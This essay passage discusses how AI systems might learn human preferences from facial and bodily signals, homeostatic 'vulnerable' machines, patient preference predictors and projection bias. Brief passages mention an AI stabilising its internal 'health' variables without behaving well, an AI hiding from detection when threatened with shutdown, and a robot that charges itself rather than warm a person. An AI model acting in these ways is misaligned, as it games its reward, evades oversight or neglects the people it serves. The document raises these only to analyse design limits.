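A face can show whether a person is pleased as well as whether she is excited. In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) tested this on a computer task modelled on an artificial hand that has to choose the right grip for an object. The agent picked a grip and moved towards the object. If the user disliked the choice, she could press a button that took 5 points from the agent and sent it back to choose again.

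The researchers compared an agent that received labels for the current object and grip with one that received only the positions of 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, taken from a webcam. The second agent learned which expressions tended to come before a button press. In the hardest version of the task, every object was new. Across 15 objects, the user pressed the button an average of 623.6 times for the agent with the labels and 137.4 times for the agent with the facial points, or 78% fewer. The second agent had learned to keep switching grips until she looked pleased, then move forward. When there were only two grips to choose from, the agent with the labels did better because it could quickly learn the right grips from the button presses.

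The comparison favours learning from the face, because a new object's label has nothing in common with the labels for earlier objects. The correct grip was as wide as the object, so an agent that could measure width might have learned this rule and applied it to every new object. All the data in the hardest version came from a single trained user. She didn't know which agent she was working with, but the researchers had asked her to be as expressive as possible and to use simple, repeatable expressions, so her smile was closer to a deliberate signal, like a second button, than to an involuntary reaction.

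The agent that watched her face also learned nothing about objects or grips. It could handle a new object only while she was watching and judging it. The network in *Visceral Machines* doesn't need the person, because it predicts a reaction from the scene. The woman with the implant is unconscious, so her assistant can't watch her face and would have to rely on a prediction.

McDuff and Kapoor mention a 2018 study in which people's smiles helped to train a system that draws sketches, and a separate group of people then responded to the sketches with more positive expressions. Brain signals could also help to train a learner. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a brief change in voltage when someone notices an error, and the learner could treat this change like a press of the button. The learner would still have to work out what the error was and whether the person minded.

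### What a bodily reaction leaves out

A racing pulse does not show whether an experience is good. A passenger on a roller coaster and a passenger in a skidding car may have very similar readings, though only the first is there for fun. McDuff and Kapoor describe their signal only as an indicator of situations that go with high arousal. It worked as a penalty in the maze because nearly everything there that raised arousal was also dangerous.

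The same reading can also have a cause unrelated to emotion. Cold narrows the blood vessels in the fingers. If the woman's body is still trying to keep its temperature at 37 degrees, it will keep blood away from her skin to save heat, and a network trained on healthy drivers might classify this as constant fear. Rescaling her readings would create a different problem. McDuff and Kapoor set each driver's smallest wave to 0 and largest to 1. If her doctors did the same with recordings made after the operation, a constant effect of the cold would disappear from the data.

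Rescaling also hides how people differ. Two of the four drivers said they had found the maze very stressful and two said a little stressful, but after rescaling all four had readings from 0 to 1. The data could therefore be used to rank the moments of one driver's run by stress, but not to compare stress between drivers. The network's typical error was 0.189 for one driver and between 0.100 and 0.116 for the others. The researchers trained the car with the model of the driver with the largest error, and report similar results with the other three. Four people are too few to show how well a model of one person's fear applies to another.

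Even a perfect reading of the body would not be a preference that the person endorses. Someone who is terrified of needles may still want the vaccine, and would be annoyed if an assistant cancelled her appointment because her pulse had jumped. The formula for the car's reward has the same limitation. The pulse determines how frightening each moment is, but λ determines how much fear is worth putting up with to get somewhere, and the researchers chose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that worked best. McDuff and Kapoor accept that emotions can harm decisions as well as help them, and leave the right balance to future work. The woman's doctors mainly want to know how she would strike that balance.

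### A machine with something to lose

A machine trained on bodily signals still has nothing at stake. The neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose to change that. They observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. A living thing has goals of its own because it has to keep its body in a condition compatible with life, and in creatures with minds, feelings express how well it is doing so. Man and Damasio suggest that a machine that had to maintain itself in a similar way might acquire a source of motivation and a way to evaluate what it does.

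They would begin by making the machine easier to damage, rather than by adding armour or computing power. Nerdist, a popular culture site, quotes their plan to start "by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability". One of their examples is a soft electronic skin containing droplets of liquid metal. A tear releases the metal and changes how well the skin conducts electricity, so the robot can detect the damage. They think such robots might behave better even without inner experience in the human sense.

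A thermostat also keeps something near a target, but how well it works does not depend on the room's temperature. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) criticise earlier "homeostatic" networks on similar grounds, because they were designed to keep an arbitrary number within a range. Man and colleagues built a network whose ability to learn depends on the handwritten digits it has to recognise. Digits from 0 to 4 lower its learning rate, which is how much each new example changes the network, and digits from 5 to 9 raise the rate.

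At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network can use the digit it is shown to change its learning rate, or leave the rate alone. If it reads an 8, for example, it can raise the rate from 0.005 to 0.0055. It decides by testing a copy of itself at each rate on the images it has just seen and picking the rate that gives better accuracy. To make the task harder, the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that the network might suddenly have to call every 0 a 9. The swap also reversed the two digits' effects on the learning rate.

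When the labels never changed, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating network. With one label swap every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. A third network, whose learning rate varied at random, performed badly and erratically.

The experiment does not establish that vulnerability produced the benefit. Man and colleagues did not include a network that tests two learning rates on recent data and keeps the better one, which a programmer could build without letting the digits affect the network's functioning. In their published pseudocode, a digit's effect also depends on how the network classifies it. A 3 misread as an 8 raises the learning rate just as an 8 would, so the mistake does not cause unexpected harm the way eating the wrong mushroom would.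 They also acknowledge that they did not compare their network with standard methods of adjusting the learning rate or test it on kinds of image it had not seen before.

Adjusting quickly to new labels would still be useful for learning preferences. Man and colleagues give the example of a pandemic, when people who used to respond to travel advertisements may suddenly prefer ones for home furnishings. But their network received the correct label after every image. The woman's assistant has no labels from her new life, so being able to learn from them quickly would not help it.

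### Priorities that change with the agent's condition

An agent with several needs also has to decide which comes first. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, first train an inner network to pursue objectives such as energy, safety and achievement in whatever proportions it is given. They then freeze it and train an outer network to set those proportions according to the agent's current state. The outer network is rewarded only for a high-level goal, such as long survival, and is given no rule that a hungry agent should look for food.

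Suppose picking fruit is worth 8 for energy and 1 for achievement, while exploring is worth −2 for energy and 9 for achievement. If the outer network gives energy a weight of 0.7 and achievement 0.3, fruit scores 5.9 and exploring scores 1.3. If it changes the weights to 0.1 and 0.9, fruit scores 1.7 and exploring scores 7.9, so the agent will explore instead, even though its skills have not changed.

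In simulated worlds with fruit trees and batteries, the outer network learned to change the weights in this way and to keep to a priority for some time. An agent might put energy first early on, for example, and turn to achievement once it could no longer recharge. On the survival task it did better than the fixed-priority agents the researchers tested, and it also beat hand-written rules for setting priorities. Liu and colleagues call the changing weights an "emotional preference", but they use the term only for this function and do not claim that the agent feels anything.

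This is a working example of preferences that depend on an agent's condition, which a fixed score for a sandwich cannot capture. But the developers still chose the objectives and the overall goal, and what the agent learned concerned its own survival, not what any person wants. Liu and colleagues prove that the outer network can match the best possible behaviour only if the inner network has already learned it. An agent that had never learned to seek warmth could not start just because its priorities had changed.

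### From its own needs to someone else's

Damasio hopes that vulnerability would also make machines kinder. Crable reports the reasoning in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* Human sociopaths can learn to recognise what other people feel and respond as expected, but they have little or no concern for anyone's pain. A language model trained to predict emotions and reply sympathetically is in a similar position, so it may still do harm. Damasio says that an empathic AI would have to act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". On this argument, an AI must be able to be harmed before it can treat another's harm as its own.

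Sociopaths are a problem for the argument because they get hungry, bleed and die like everyone else, and Crable notes that they fear the consequences of their actions for themselves. So being vulnerable is not enough to make someone care about others. According to an essay published by Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, sharks and dolphins can both feel, but only dolphins can feel for others. The essay suggests that such caring probably began with parents looking after their young. It concludes that anyone who builds a machine with feelings must also give it the ability to care, which implies that having feelings would not by itself make the machine care.

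The homeostatic reward formula does not by itself reward a robot for meeting a person's needs. Suppose a storm has cut off the electricity, and the woman is at home with a robot that is 6 units short of charge. The emergency supply can either recharge the robot fully or run a heater that restores her four missing degrees. If the robot's drive is simply its distance from its own set point, charging gives it a reward of 6 and heating her gives it none, so it will charge itself. Its designers could add her shortage of warmth to its drive, multiplied by some weight, c. Heating her would then give a reward of 4c, and the robot would do it if c were greater than 1.5.

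Having a battery does not determine the value of c. A robot that did not need charge would heat her for any value above 0, so in this case needing charge makes the robot less likely to help. The designers would also have to know her set point, which the implant may have lowered.

A defender of Damasio could object that empathy is not an extra term in a formula, because a person who sees someone shivering imagines being cold, finds it unpleasant, and so has a reason to help. Man and colleagues describe the earlier proposal in roughly these terms. They ask what could go wrong with robots optimised for self-preservation, and answer that such robots need more feelings so that they can understand the self-interest of others. But a robot could use that understanding to harm people as well as to help them. Its understanding would also depend on its needs being similar to theirs. Computers tend to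 overheat, so a robot that judged the woman with the implant by its own needs might conclude that the implant had helped her.

Crable describes a more direct version, in which some internal variables represent the machine's "health". Undesired actions destabilise these variables and good actions stabilise them. This could discourage bad behaviour, but somebody must first decide which actions are undesired. A machine that had learned to value its health might also look for ways to stabilise the variables without behaving well. Crable makes a similar point about threatening an AI system with shutdown, which might only encourage it to avoid detection.

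### Whether a body would bring human morality with it

The philosopher Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that designers would not have to add concern for others separately. He is replying to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Cruz accepts this as a logical possibility but argues that a machine with intelligence as general and adaptable as ours would need a body, or at least need to experience the world as if it had one. It would then live under the conditions that gave rise to human morality: resources are finite, individuals need one another's cooperation to flourish, and everyone relies on tools, knowledge and customs that others have built. He therefore expects the values of such machines to vary no more than human values do.

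Under these conditions, people and machines face the same problem but may solve it differently. Cruz himself says that when two agents need the same resource, they may come into conflict or use deception, or they may share the resource or change their goals. In every case each agent has to take the other into account, but even a thief does that when he waits for the householder to go out. Cruz also admits that people often act immorally. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) conclude in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* that machines with intentions of their own might favour human interests no more than people have favoured those of outsiders or other species. People have enslaved one another despite having nearly identical bodies and needs.

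Cruz gives the dog as his example of an embodied intelligence that fits into human life. Bonobos and dolphins outperform dogs in many ways, but dogs are better at responding to our emotions and finding their way around our social world. He credits this partly to massive selective breeding, and the breeding seems to explain more than the body does. Wolves also have bodies, live in groups and have to share their food, but dogs are safer around people because people spent thousands of years choosing the ones that behaved well.

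Cruz's case rests partly on how he defines intelligence. He says that a machine whose goals were too alien would seem clever to us but not fully intelligent. That may be a reasonable way to use the word, but it wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous. Cruz also points out that machines need not start life helpless and in need of parents. If the Edge essay is right about where caring came from, a machine could therefore have a body and still lack the early dependence that led mammals to look after one another.

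### Intelligence without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that general intelligence does not need a body. They define intelligence as having motivation, predicting signals, understanding causes and learning from experience. Motivation requires ranking states as better or worse, and they argue that this ranking has to come from a connection with something outside the agent's own symbols. That connection could be hunger or pain, but it could also be human feedback on which of a language model's answers are better. In their view, survival is just a difficult long-term goal, and a sufficiently difficult goal in a digital world could require as much intelligence.

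Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money on the internet. It could sell bug fixes, write small programs, compare its profits and put more effort into whatever paid best. A person could help with tasks such as proving that it was not a bot. None of this seems to require a body. Ma and Narayanan concede that artificial intelligence will probably emerge first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. They also concede that different definitions might lead to different conclusions.

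Ma and Narayanan's argument counts against Cruz, who holds that intelligence requires a body, but it is about intelligence, not values. They say that feelings are a human property and that an uncaring program could be intelligent if it achieved its goals. Damasio could agree with all of this, since uncaring intelligence is what worries him. Ma and Narayanan also allow that a body may be necessary for physical intuition, but they dismiss the point because an agent can achieve goals in a digital world without it. That reason is weaker for an assistant that has to predict how someone will cope with permanent cold.

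Their definition of embodiment, as presence in physical space, also doesn't separate machines that have needs from machines that don't. It includes a robot arm in a car factory, which has no needs, and excludes the digit-reading network, which has some. The outsider argument was specifically about human responses, which neither machine has.

A more useful experiment would test whether having needs improves an agent's predictions about people. Researchers could train three agents on the same records of what people choose in ordinary weather. The first agent would have to keep its own temperature within a range to keep working. The second would have no such need but would receive a formula for how body temperature affects people. The third would have only the records. All three would then predict what people choose in severe cold. If the first agent did best, having the need would seem to help,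 provided that the agent's temperature range resembled the human one. If the second did equally well, it would be enough to represent the need without having it. The salt experiment gives some reason to expect the second result, because a learner could have used the homeostatic formula to predict the rats' reversal without running short of sodium itself.

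## Predicting choices about illnesses the person has never had

Hospitals regularly face a more ordinary version of the problem of the woman with the implant. When a patient cannot decide for herself, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Many of these choices concern conditions the patient has never been in, such as life on a ventilator or after a severe stroke. Unlike a language model, surrogates have felt pain and breathlessness, and many have known the patient for years. Their accuracy in predicting patients' choices therefore gives some idea of how much those advantages help.

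### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

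Surrogates get about one choice in three wrong, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates the patients had picked were no more accurate than others, and neither were those who had discussed the patients' wishes with them beforehand. So even people with human feelings and long acquaintance with the patient often predict wrongly. Every surrogate had a human body, so the review doesn't show that having one is useless for this task.

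### Predictions from surveys and past choices

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an algorithm, the patient preference predictor, that would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built a first version with machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that hospital records are likely to contain, and a third added more about the person's preferences.

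The researchers divided the data into five parts, trained each model on four of them and tested it on the fifth, then rotated the parts. The best average accuracy was 70.6%. All three models predicted people's answers better than the people's partners did. That comparison is more informative than the gap between 70.6% and 68%, because the partners and the models predicted the same people's answers to the same question.

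Accuracy alone can mislead when most people give the same answer. If 65% of a group want resuscitation, a program that answers "yes" for everyone scores 65% while using no information about the individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports an example from general survey questions, where researchers gave language models information about particular people and had the models answer as them. The models scored 72.65%. People who answered the same questions twice scored 81.63% against their own earlier answers, so the models seemed to reach 89% of the human level. But predicting the average answer to each question scored 75.56%, higher than the models, without using any information about the individual.

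A language model may also be able to learn a patient's priorities from her earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long term, limits on health, and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 53% with five examples and 64% with ten, and improved little with further examples.

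These choices are closer to the woman's problem than word ratings are, because they show how much survival or money someone would give up to avoid poor health. However, synthetic patients follow whatever pattern the researchers' method produced, without misreading a question or changing their minds as real patients may. The data also came from people who had had cancer, so the test provides little evidence about predicting the choices of someone who has never been seriously ill.

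Examples of a person's decisions don't always help a language model predict that person's other decisions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney led to little or no systematic improvement in their predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when people had to choose, and 76% when they could also be undecided. So the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. These were moral choices about strangers, though, and a model might be better at predicting people's choices about their own treatment.

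A system could also ask people to explain their priorities. Suppose one used varied dilemmas to draw out the reasoning of 12 patients, then predicted 82% of their choices correctly. With so few patients, changing one patient's score from 100% to 50% would lower the average by about four percentage points. The 68% figure for surrogates also comes from other studies, with different patients and questions, so the gap between 68% and 82% would not measure how much better the system was.

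NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a similar system in Singapore, which presents scenarios to learn how someone's priorities, such as longevity, comfort and independence, change with the circumstances. It reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but not how many people took part. Agreement may also be easier to achieve than prediction if participants saw the system's suggestion before judging it. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an AI agent to speak for them in future medical decisions. They studied how participants coped with the task and how much control they wanted to keep, which is useful for designing such a system but doesn't establish its accuracy.

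### Generating an answer or finding the evidence

Some critics objected that Rid and Wendler's proposal would decide for a patient using facts such as age and religion, which she shares with many people who disagree with her. A group including Rid and Wendler has since proposed a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a language model further trained on the patient's own messages, records or interviews. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the idea against its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They accept that language models can be inconsistent and sensitive to wording, but reply that people are too. They add that surrogates often guess wrongly and that some patients have no surrogate, so the alternative to an imperfect predictor may be another imperfect guess, or no evidence about the patient's wishes.

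To show that a P4 is feasible, Earp and colleagues cite a study that simulated 1,052 people from interviews about their lives. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. They suggest that about 85% accuracy on treatment choices would be much better than most surrogates manage. But the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so the simulations' actual accuracy was lower. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that does 85% as well gets 68% right.

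Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma. Alice is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. Suppose that a month earlier she wrote to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A P4 trained on the message might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family could read the message themselves. They would also see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, which the training process discards. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the P4 will still produce an answer based on patterns in other people's writing, and her family may mistake it for her own view.

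In a third version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers withdrawing life support from paralysed people a sin, and she often repeated its view. Recently she has told a friend that she has doubts, while telling her family what they expect to hear. Marchegiani argues that a P4 would probably reproduce the older view because it appears more often. She proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search Alice's records for statements on both sides and quote them with their dates and sources. The retriever would expose more of Alice's private life than a P4 would, and her family would still have to decide what the statements mean.

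The dilemma overlooks evidence that is relevant but not decisive. The woman with the implant never wrote about living at 33 degrees, but she may have given up a medicine that made her queasy, turned down a job in a cold city and kept working through a winter when her heating failed. None of these facts settles whether she would accept a day of nausea each week to be warm, but a predictor that combined them might do better than chance. Much like her friends, it would be using her own history, even though it had learned from other people how such facts bear on the choice.

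Marchegiani's objection about transparency is harder to answer. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could give reasons, such as an old email in which a patient said he would never want to live like a friend's father who had had a stroke. Relatives could then judge how much the email matters. But a language model can invent a plausible reason, and Marchegiani points out that nobody can reliably trace a P4's answer to a particular message in its training data. A system that first retrieved messages and then made a prediction from them would at least let relatives check that the messages exist. She accepts that experiments must settle whether a P4 is more accurate than such a system, but thinks it would probably have to be much more accurate to justify the loss of transparency.

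### What a correct prediction matches

Researchers need to know the right answer to score any of these methods, but they usually cannot find it out for an unconscious patient. Earp and colleagues explain that she may have left no record, cannot answer now, and may die without recovering. Even if she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. They therefore recommend the established test, which is to ask people who can still make decisions what they would choose in carefully described hypothetical situations, and compare their answers with the predictions.

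A prediction therefore counts as correct if it matches what someone says while imagining an illness. The 68% for surrogates and the 70.6% for the Swiss models both measure how often this happens. Herington and Kluger, two critics of the P4, object that patients often predict their own future preferences poorly. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 should be judged against the available alternatives, which have the same weakness. That is a fair defence of using a P4 where hospitals already rely on surrogates or written instructions, but comparing these methods will not reveal any mistake they all share.

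Some of these mistakes are factual errors. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that people who overestimated how often resuscitation succeeds were more likely to want it. The data came from 1,469 adults aged 58 or over in the Swiss part of the European survey that Starke and colleagues used. The association does not prove that the false belief caused the preference, since people who want to be resuscitated may prefer to think it works. But if the belief did cause the preference, a model could score well by predicting which patients are misinformed.

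Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should aim at a patient's deeper preferences and values, even when something such as a terror of needles would make her choose differently. This seems a better target, but the usual test does not measure it. A model that predicted "yes" based on a patient's deeper values would lose a point every time fear made the patient answer "no".

### Imagining a state one is not in

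People can also have all the facts about a future state and still misjudge what they will want in it. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen showed this with hunger. They asked office workers to choose a snack that would be delivered a week later, either just after lunch, when the workers could expect to be full, or late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry. The workers also made their choice at one of these two times, so some were hungry when they chose and others were not. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

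| When they chose | For delivery when hungry | For delivery when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

People allowed for how hungry they would be at delivery, which changed the figures by 30 to 36 percentage points. But their hunger when choosing also changed the figures by 16 to 22 points, although that hunger would be gone a week later. Everyone in the study had been hungry thousands of times, so inexperience cannot explain the error.

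The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin call this projection bias. In their model, a person's forecast lies between what an outcome will be worth to her in the future state and what it would be worth in her present one:

forecast = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

Here α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the bias. Suppose the woman, before her operation, tried to imagine the choice between cold and nausea. Once she was cold, a week of warmth would be worth 10 to her and avoiding a day of nausea would be worth 7, so she would accept the treatment. While she is warm and well, both have a present value of 0. If α is 0.4, she forecasts 6 for the warmth and 4.2 for avoiding nausea. She underestimates both but still correctly predicts that she would accept. If someone asks her while she is seasick on a ferry, avoiding nausea is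 already worth 7 to her, so she forecasts the full 7. Her forecast for the warmth is still 6, so she says she would refuse.

An assistant that found only the answer she gave on the ferry would predict her stated preference correctly but get her later one wrong. Knowing that she was seasick would help, just as knowing the rats' sodium level helps to interpret their choices about salt. The equation can correct her answer only if someone has measured α and knows how she would feel in the new state, and nobody knows how she would feel with the implant.

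Forecasts about longer periods tend to go wrong in another way. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings. University lecturers, for example, expected to be unhappier after being refused a permanent post than lecturers who had been refused one actually were. People concentrate on the event and forget the rest of their lives, and they overlook how well they usually come to terms with disappointment. The woman might therefore underestimate how much the cold would trouble her on a particular evening but overestimate how much it would spoil the next ten years, so a learner cannot correct her forecasts by moving them all in the same direction.

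### Disability from outside and from inside

In 1994, Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues asked emergency-care staff to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92% of a comparison group with such injuries were. The staff treated accident victims at work, so general medical knowledge had not eliminated this difference.

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger called this kind of mismatch the disability paradox in 1999. They interviewed people with serious and persistent disabilities, and more than half rated their quality of life as good or excellent, although many outsiders would have expected it to be poor. In a 2005 study by Jason Riis and colleagues, 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people recorded their moods over a week. The two groups' average moods were about the same, but the healthy people had expected patients to feel much worse.

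Adaptation probably explains part of the difference. People learn new skills, change their ambitions and stop comparing every day with life before the injury. But the ratings need careful interpretation, because the surveys miss people who died or were too ill to take part, and someone who calls her life "good" after an injury may be using a different standard than she did before. Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. Richard Lucas did this in 2007 with large German and British surveys and found that life satisfaction dropped after the onset of a lasting disability and recovered little on average. Most people could still be glad to be alive despite this drop.

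People who have lived both with and without a condition can still disagree about how good life with it is, so asking them does not settle the matter. Dylan Smith and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who currently had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, rated life with one higher than former patients did. Former patients have to remember life with a colostomy, and their present good health may affect that memory. Current patients have the same difficulty in remembering good health.

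### When the experience changes the preferences

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices raise a deeper problem than inaccurate forecasting. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, as with tasting a new fruit. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most. Having a child or becoming disabled can be both.

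In standard decision theory, a person assigns a value to each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Paul argues that someone facing a transformative experience cannot do this in the usual way, because she cannot imagine the outcome well enough to value it. Even if she could, she would have to decide whether to use her present preferences or the ones the experience would give her. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be like.

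One reply is that people can rely on testimony. Someone deciding whether to have a child can ask parents how satisfied they are, without knowing what parenthood feels like. Paul thinks that deciding on such evidence alone means setting aside one's own view of how to live, and that average reports may not fit a particular person. These objections matter less for an AI whose task is to predict. It has no view of its own to set aside, and it can predict that a paralysed patient will be glad to be alive without imagining paralysis. However accurate its predictions become, they don't settle which preferences it should predict.

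### Alice before and after the crash

Suppose that if doctors keep Alice alive, she will recover her mind completely but be paralysed, and will live for another 20 years. On a scale where a year of good health scores 1 and being dead scores 0, Alice would have scored each year of paralysis −0.1 before the crash, slightly worse than death. Twenty years come to −2, so she would have refused life support. But suppose that people with her injury typically score the first two years −0.5 each, while they grieve and relearn daily tasks, and every later year 0.6. Their total is −1 + 10.8 = 9.8. If Alice adapts as they did, she will be glad that the doctors ignored her message.

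A predictor trained on her messages would output "refuse", and one trained on survivors' reports would output "treat". Both could be accurate, because they predict different things. More messages or survivors' reports would make each prediction more certain, but the two would still disagree.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing such choices should combine the values of their past, present and future selves, weighting each. If the earlier Alice gets a weight of w and the later Alice gets 1 − w, treatment scores −2w + 9.8(1 − w). This is positive, so the doctors should treat her, if w is below about 0.83. Neither data set contains w. The calculation also assumes that 0.6 means the same to both Alices, which is doubtful if her standards have changed.

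It helps to know why she would have refused. She may have believed that paralysed people are miserable, as most of the emergency staff apparently did. The survivors' reports are strong evidence against that belief, so a correct estimate of her informed preference might be "treat". But she may have known that she would probably adapt and still objected, because she did not want to become a person who was content with that life. The survivors' reports are not evidence against this objection, and overriding her refusal would replace her values with someone else's.

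The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has argued that later gladness is a poor guide in such cases. People usually become attached to the lives they have, so a person can be glad of an outcome that she had good reason to avoid. If the doctors let Alice die, however, she can't complain afterward. A learner that relied on patients' feedback would therefore receive it only from those whom doctors had treated, and never from those whom doctors had wrongly let die.

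Her message to her friend does not show which reason she had, and a retriever would only display the same words. Someone could have told her beforehand how survivors rate their lives and asked whether that changed her mind. Funer and Hempeler (2026) call for more investment in digital tools that support such planning, and warn against letting enthusiasm for prediction overshadow it. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of effort have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. A tool that records people's reasons might do better than a yes-or-no form, but researchers would have to test it.

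The survivors' reports may be more useful when nobody can establish what a patient would have chosen. Doctors then often ask what would be best for her. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, argue that preference predictors could make such decisions faster and more accurate, even if doctors cannot respect a patient's individual wishes by relying on data about other people. Alice's message would still count, since going against someone's values can be bad for her, but the system would no longer be trying to predict only what she would have chosen.

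Timing also matters. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, report that no hospital has adopted a preference predictor in the 18 years since the first proposal. They blame a design that imitates written instructions by giving a few general preferences that don't vary with setting or time. In the example, Alice's scores are negative for two years and positive afterwards, so any single prediction of her "preference about paralysis" would be wrong for part of her life.

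### Testing a model on both answers

A good test of a language model would check separately whether it can predict what people without an illness expect it to be like and what patients experience. Health economists already collect suitable data. In a method called time trade-off, they ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given condition. Someone who answers seven values each year in that condition at 0.7 of a year in full health. Some respondents are patients, and others are members of the public imagining the condition. A model trained only on the public's answers would learn to reproduce their view, including any mistakes in it.

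Researchers could give a model descriptions of many conditions and ask it to predict how people value life with each one, both before they have it and while they live with it. A model that had merely learned that dialysis or paralysis sounds terrible would predict low values for both. Language models closely match people's ratings of how unpleasant words are, but this does not show how the test would turn out, because most people who rate "paralysis" are not paralysed. Cheng and colleagues tested trade-offs of survival against health and cost, but they did not compare what people expected before an illness with how they felt during it.

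The snack study offers a smaller version of the same test. Given that a woman has just eaten lunch, a model could predict which snack she will order for next week and which one she will want when it arrives. To get both right, it would have to represent her future hunger and her failure to allow for it. A model that got only the order right could predict her forecasts but would be a poor guide to what she will want.

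Researchers can compare a model's predictions about paralysis and dialysis with accounts from thousands of patients. If the model's errors on these conditions followed a regular pattern, researchers could try correcting its prediction for the implant in the same way. They would be assuming that people get used to permanent cold about as well as they get used to paralysis or dialysis, and the woman will be the first person who can say whether that is true.

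## How learned preferences carry over to new situations

Predictions about most new situations are easier to check than predictions about the woman's, because people in those situations soon know what they want, and researchers can compare their choices with a model's predictions. But a model that predicts past choices very well can still fail this test, because different preferences may explain the same past choices and still lead to different choices in a new situation.

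### Why past choices leave the next one open

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare assistant whose user keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her treatment options, even if she has to wait longer. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. The assistant could conclude that she wants a say in her treatment, or that she likes family doctors.

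*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses a common version of the Bradley–Terry model, which scores an option by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. Suppose there are two features, explaining the options and practising family medicine, each counted as 1 if a doctor has it and 0 if not. So far, every choice the user has made has been between a doctor with both features and a doctor with neither. The gap between their scores is the sum of the two weights, so any weights that add up to 2 give a probability of 0.88 that she will choose the doctor with both.

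She then needs a specialist, and has to choose between a heart surgeon who explains everything and a family doctor who explains nothing. The gap is now the first weight minus the second, and the predictions differ:

| Weight on explaining | Weight on family medicine | Chance of the usual choice | Chance that she picks the surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
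| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A thousand more choices of the old kind would not help, just as more choices at normal sodium levels would not have revealed the rats' appetite for salt. Something other than the data has to decide between the rows, often a technical default. Many developers penalise a model for large weights, for example by the sum of their squares, so that it does not overreact to noise. That penalty is 4 for the first and last rows and 2 for the middle one, so the learner will choose the middle row and can only guess about the surgeon.

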